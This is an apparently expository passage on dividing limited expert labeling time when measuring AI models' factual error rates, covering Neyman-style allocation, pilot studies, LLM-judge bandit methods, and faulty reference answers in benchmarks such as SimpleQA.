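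Treating one verdict as final is sometimes a problem. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites ChaosNLI, a 2020 experiment in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, a task similar to checking a claim against a source. The new majority differed from the original majority label on 25% of the examples from one dataset and 32% from another. The experiment used selected examples, so the share in ordinary data may well be lower, and the annotators were not checking specialist claims. When experts disagree in this way, the estimated error rate depends on who did the labeling, and the standard errors above do not include that uncertainty. Evaluators can include it by having several experts label the same random subset and reporting how much the estimate varies between experts.

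## Dividing expert time between datasets

An evaluation often covers several datasets, and a label on one can take ten times as long as a label on another. The rule for dividing expert time between them is a version of Neyman allocation that also accounts for each dataset's weight in the final score and how long its labels take.

If the headline score is a weighted average of the datasets' error rates, its variance is

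Σ *a*²*S*² / *n*,

with one term for each dataset. Here *a* is the dataset's weight, *n* is its number of labels, and *S* is the spread, meaning the standard deviation of expert verdicts that remains after evaluators have grouped claims by machine score. In the invented dataset, where 3% of claims are false, the spread is 0.17 without a scorer, 0.15 with proportional strata and 0.12 with the Neyman allocation.

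The derivation is the same as for strata, except that it compares minutes instead of labels. If a label takes *c* minutes, each minute lowers a dataset's term by about *a*²*S*²/(*c n*²). Making this amount equal across the datasets gives

*n* ∝ *a S* / √*c*.

SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a widely used sampling program, gives the same formula, with each stratum weighted by its size.

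### An average score or a claim about one field

Take 40 hours of expert time (2,400 minutes) and three equally weighted datasets:

- encyclopedic questions, with a spread of 0.2 and 2 minutes per label
- legal questions, with a spread of 0.4 and 10 minutes per label
- clinical questions, with a spread of 0.4 and 20 minutes per label

If the scorer were no help, these spreads would correspond to error rates of about 4%, 20% and 20%. The times are also invented, but Fan and colleagues' annotators needed about five minutes per research claim.

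The weights are equal, so they cancel, and the number of labels for each dataset is proportional to *S*/√*c*, which is 0.141, 0.126 and 0.089. The 2,400 minutes are enough for about 102, 91 and 64 labels. The clinical dataset gets the fewest labels but takes more than half of the time.

| Division of 40 hours | Encyclopedic labels | Legal labels | Clinical labels | Standard error on each (points) | Standard error on the average (points) |
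|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the average | 102 | 91 | 64 | 2.0, 4.2, 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Equal precision | 20 | 79 | 79 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Equal numbers | 75 | 75 | 75 | 2.3, 4.6, 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Clinical only | 0 | 0 | 120 | 3.7 (clinical) | None |

For equal precision, *S*²/*n* has to be the same in every dataset, so the number of labels is proportional to *S*². Cost then affects how precise the results are but not how the labels divide. (The rounded numbers take ten minutes too long, and dropping one clinical label fixes that. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, gives methods for finding whole-number allocations within a budget.)

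The allocation in the first row suits a headline score, such as one used to track a model across versions. It is a poor basis for saying that a model is safe for clinical use, because a standard error of 5 points means a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Equal precision suits a report that makes a separate claim about each field. If the only claim is about clinical questions, experts should spend all their time on those, and even 40 hours may be too little. Reducing the clinical standard error to 2 points would take 400 labels, or 133 hours.

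Weighting datasets by how often people ask each kind of question worsens the conflict. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the rule assigns 511 encyclopedic labels and only 40 clinical ones. The standard error is then 1.1 points for the average and 6.3 points for the clinical error rate. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter on survey sampling, describes a compromise called balanced allocation, which divides part of the sample equally to guarantee each group some precision and allocates the rest by the rule for the average.

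Equal numbers of labels do almost as well as the best split here, because the encyclopedic questions take less expert time to label but also vary less, and the two effects nearly cancel. Small departures from the best split usually make little difference. For a family of survey designs between proportional and Neyman allocation, *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that the region around the optimum is flat.

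Improving the automated scorer can reduce the error more than improving the split of expert time. If a newer scoring model halved the clinical spread to 0.2, the best split of 40 hours would give a standard error of 1.7 points on the average. Reaching that with the old scorer would take about 75 hours.

### Learning the spread from a pilot

Evaluators seldom know the spread in advance. They can estimate it by having experts label a few random claims from each dataset, then calculating how much the verdicts vary among claims with similar scores. They can also use this pilot to measure how long a label takes. Ten labels from each dataset would take 5 hours 20 minutes, and all of them would count toward the final plan, which needs more than ten from each.

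A small pilot can mislead when errors are rare. With an error rate of about 4%, a pilot of ten encyclopedic labels contains no errors 65% of the time, which makes the estimated spread zero. Even at 20%, ten clinical labels contain no errors in about one pilot in nine. An evaluator who trusted the clinical result would collect no more clinical labels and report a clinical error rate of zero. The average would be about 7 points too low, with a reported standard error of only 1.1 points.

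A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct claim to each pilot. Ten clinical labels without an error then give an estimated spread of 0.28 instead of zero. This is still well below the true spread of 0.4, but the resulting split of expert time raises the standard error of the average only from 2.27 to 2.31 points.

Even an estimate of variance that is right on average can often be too low. In their October 2026 comparison of sampling methods, Liu and colleagues examined an unbiased estimate of variance on 19 question-answering systems, with a pilot and 250 labels per system. Its median was 55% to 75% of the correct value, because occasional large overestimates offset many underestimates.

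The pilot is therefore better for catching a large mistake in the plan than for fine-tuning it. If the clinical spread were 0.2 instead of 0.4, keeping the original split would give the average a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 for the best split. Evaluators can reasonably keep their planned sample sizes unless the pilot estimate of a spread or labeling time differs from the assumed value by more than a factor of two. Keeping the plan also avoids most of the bias that arises when pilot results determine later sample sizes.

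### Bandit methods for machine judgments

Two papers from 2026 treat a similar problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines whose payouts a gambler has to learn by playing. An LLM judge can give the same answer a different score each time, so *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) treats each answer as a slot machine and each scoring of that answer as a play. The aim is to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score.

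If the variance of the judge's scores, σ², is known for each answer, the program always queries the judge about the answer with the largest σ²/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries about that answer so far. The number of queries per answer ends up proportional to its σ². If the variances are unknown, the program first queries the judge equally often about every answer. It then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance, so that it doesn't stop querying too soon when an answer's first few scores are identical. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers, the method needed about half as many queries as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst error.

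Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, add several judges with different costs. Their theorem contains both rules for dividing labels between datasets. The number of queries should be proportional to σ/√*c* to minimize the total squared error, and to σ² to minimize the worst error. Applied to datasets instead of answers, the first rule gives the 102, 91 and 64 labels, and the second gives the 20, 79 and 79.

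The formulas also apply to expert labels, but the test results do not, because both papers tested the allocation of machine judgments. A judge that makes the same mistake every time has a variance of zero, so the program would soon stop querying it. Lee and colleagues assume that each judge's scores are right on average, which they describe as an idealization.

Their safeguard against underestimating variance also needs far more data than an expert pilot provides. It adds a fixed amount to every estimated spread. For three datasets with ten yes-or-no labels each, at 95% confidence, that amount is about 1.1. The spread of yes-or-no labels is at most about 0.5, so the added amount would far outweigh the pilot's own estimates.

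### Choosing texts to test the scorer

Experts also label texts to find out whether a scorer is good enough to use. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, published in June, propose a way of choosing those texts:

1. The judge under test and several other models score every text.
2. A program calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models over the whole collection.
3. The program draws 20 random sets of texts, each as large as the experts have time for.
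4. It keeps the set on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole collection.
5. Experts score only that set, and their agreement with the judge is the estimate.

Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, on 15 sets of human ratings. With 5 to 50 labels, Metric Match had an average error 18.7% lower than random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In their medical example, it needed 25 labels where random selection needed 50. If an expert takes five minutes per label and is paid $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67. According to the paper, this is the most the method saved on that dataset, and the hourly rate is high.

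These figures are averages over many trials, but an evaluator chooses texts only once. In single trials, Metric Match beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels the two performed about equally well. The method requires almost nothing beyond the extra machine scores, so even a small advantage may be worthwhile. But it works only if the texts on which the judge agrees unusually well with other models are also those on which it agrees unusually well with experts, and likewise for unusually poor agreement. This would not hold where all the models make the same mistakes.

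The ratings in these tests were also on scales such as 1 to 5. If 3% of claims are false, a random set of 50 contains one or two errors, which is too few to estimate recall well, whichever random set is chosen.

### Labels that last and labels that expire

A corrected reference answer can be used to evaluate every later model that gets the same question, while a verdict on one model's output is useful mainly for evaluating that model. If an expert spends 20 minutes on a correction and ten models then answer the question, the correction takes two minutes of expert time per model. Procedures such as Audit-then-Score produce these corrections when a model's evidence turns out to be better than the existing label.

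Correcting annotations can change results more than any refinement in sampling. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items. The accuracy of leading models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points when measured against the corrected answers.

Reference answers work best for questions with short answers. A long response can contain claims that no reference covers, and an expert still has to judge those. Reference answers can also become outdated when the facts change, such as when a new edition of a medical guideline is published. Recording the source and edition with each answer at least lets reviewers see which answers need rechecking.

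#### Wrong answers in SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built it at OpenAI and describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They designed the questions so that the answers would not change over time. For example, a question about a character's partner in the series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Two people answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if their answers agreed.

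To estimate how many reference answers were still faulty, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. A ChatGPT-based grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong, and the team examined each one:

- 15 were mistakes by the grader
- 7 were incomplete answers
- 6 contradicted the source that the third person had cited
- 28 revealed a real problem with the question or its reference answer

The estimate is therefore 2.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. Typical problems were ambiguous questions and reputable sources that disagreed. The true figure may be higher, because the check could not find a mistake that all three people had made. They could easily make the same mistake if they relied on the same web page, and Wikipedia was a source for about four fifths of the questions.

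In 2025 GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, according to Fan and colleagues, which is 4.9 points short of a perfect score. If the grader marked the model wrong on every faulty question, those questions would account for about three fifths of the shortfall. The real share is uncertain, because a model can also match a faulty reference answer and get credit for it. At this level, a one-point difference between two models is very weak evidence of which one hallucinates less. Experts' time would probably be better spent correcting reference answers than checking either model's output.

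Google researchers later did much of this work in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which reduced the dataset to 1,000 questions. They made most of the cuts for reasons other than wrong answers. The original included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, and many others relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. But of the 1,218 questions that reached the check for conflicting sources, the team removed 145, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. The team also corrected some answers and gave numerical ones an acceptable range.

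These repairs raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, from 54.0 to 58.4. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. The team then removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. The net gain of 1.6 points therefore hides most of the 4.4-point gain from the repairs.

The 12% does not estimate the error rate in the original dataset, because at several earlier stages Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that leading models got wrong, and a model can appear wrong because the reference answer is faulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect in image recognition. On images selected because earlier models had failed on them, 36 other models scored only 22%, and 48% of their apparent errors were due to wrong labels. On the images whose labels had passed a check, the same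 models scored 44%. A benchmark that keeps only hard questions therefore needs more expert checking of its answers than an ordinary one.

Evaluators can use models to find suspect reference answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, then checked flagged questions against authoritative sources. Of the flags checked, 23.8% were real errors in the reference. Finding about one error for every four flags is a good use of expert time, though the method misses any error that most models share with the reference.

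### Choosing the best system

When an evaluation is meant to pick one model out of several, more accurate scores for the individual models do not guarantee a better choice. Liu and colleagues found this with 19 question-answering systems, using a score-based split that gives fewer labels to strata where the scorer is confident. With 250 labels per system, this split reduced the error for most systems, but it picked the best system in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%.

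The choice depends on the differences between systems. For two estimated error rates, A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, as happens when experts label both systems' answers to the same questions. A sample with too many hard questions makes both systems look worse but barely changes the difference between them. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points when the samples are independent and 2.0 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

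The score-based split weakened this effect by giving each system a different mix of questions. Across all pairs of systems, lower covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the variance of the differences. For the best system and the two closest to it, however, most of the increase came from less accurate estimates for those systems. An average improvement over 19 systems doesn't help identify the best one if the estimates for the top few don't improve.

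The best method also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One of the pilot-based procedures ordered pairs of systems correctly more often than proportional sampling did and picked the best system slightly more often, but it was slightly worse at identifying the top three. Evaluators who want to find the best system should label the same questions for every system. If they have old labels, they should also use them to test how often a method would have picked the best system.

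Comparing models also uses up labels quickly. If forty hours were divided between ten models, each model would get only about 10 encyclopedic, 9 legal and 6 clinical labels, and the standard error on each model's average would be about 7 points.

### A worked order of spending

The 40 hours in the example also have to pay for work that doesn't measure the error rate. One reasonable plan for a single model is:

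| Step | Encyclopedic labels | Legal labels | Clinical labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 h 20 min |
| 2. Calibration | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 h |
| 3. Critical cases | 0 | 0 | 18 | 6 h |
| 4. Random audit | 51 | 45 | 29 | 18 h 52 min |
| 5. Reserve for disputes | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 h 48 min |

The pilot comes first because it can show that labeling a claim takes twice as long as planned, or that experts can't apply the definition of an error. Its claims are sampled at random, so their labels also count towards the estimate of the error rate.

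For calibration, experts label legal and clinical claims that the scorer rated with low confidence. The evaluators use these labels to improve the scorer's instructions and decide which cases to escalate. Seventeen labels can expose a bad instruction, but establishing a limit on the scorer's errors would take hundreds. An evaluator who needs such a limit should look for older labels on similar material or drop one of the datasets.

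The critical cases are the claims with the highest expected harm, such as those about drug doses. Experts check them before the audit in case time runs short. Because these claims and the calibration claims are not chosen at random, the evaluators leave both out of the estimated error rate and report any errors in them separately.

The pilot and the random audit together provide 61, 55 and 39 labels for the three datasets, in the same proportions as the best split for estimating the average. The standard error of the average is 2.9 points, compared with 2.3 if all 40 hours had gone to random labels. The standard error for the clinical dataset is 6.4 points, which is too large to support a safety claim.

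The reserve is time for a second expert to repeat a fifth of the random labels and for someone to settle the disagreements. In *SALUS* (2026), two doctoral students checked 298 database queries and agreed on 86% of them, and two professors decided the rest. At that rate, the 31 repeated labels would produce four or five disputes. These would fit into the remaining 54 minutes if each took about as long as an ordinary label, but clinical disputes could easily take longer. If the evaluators put the audit claims in random order at the start, experts can use any leftover time to continue down the list.
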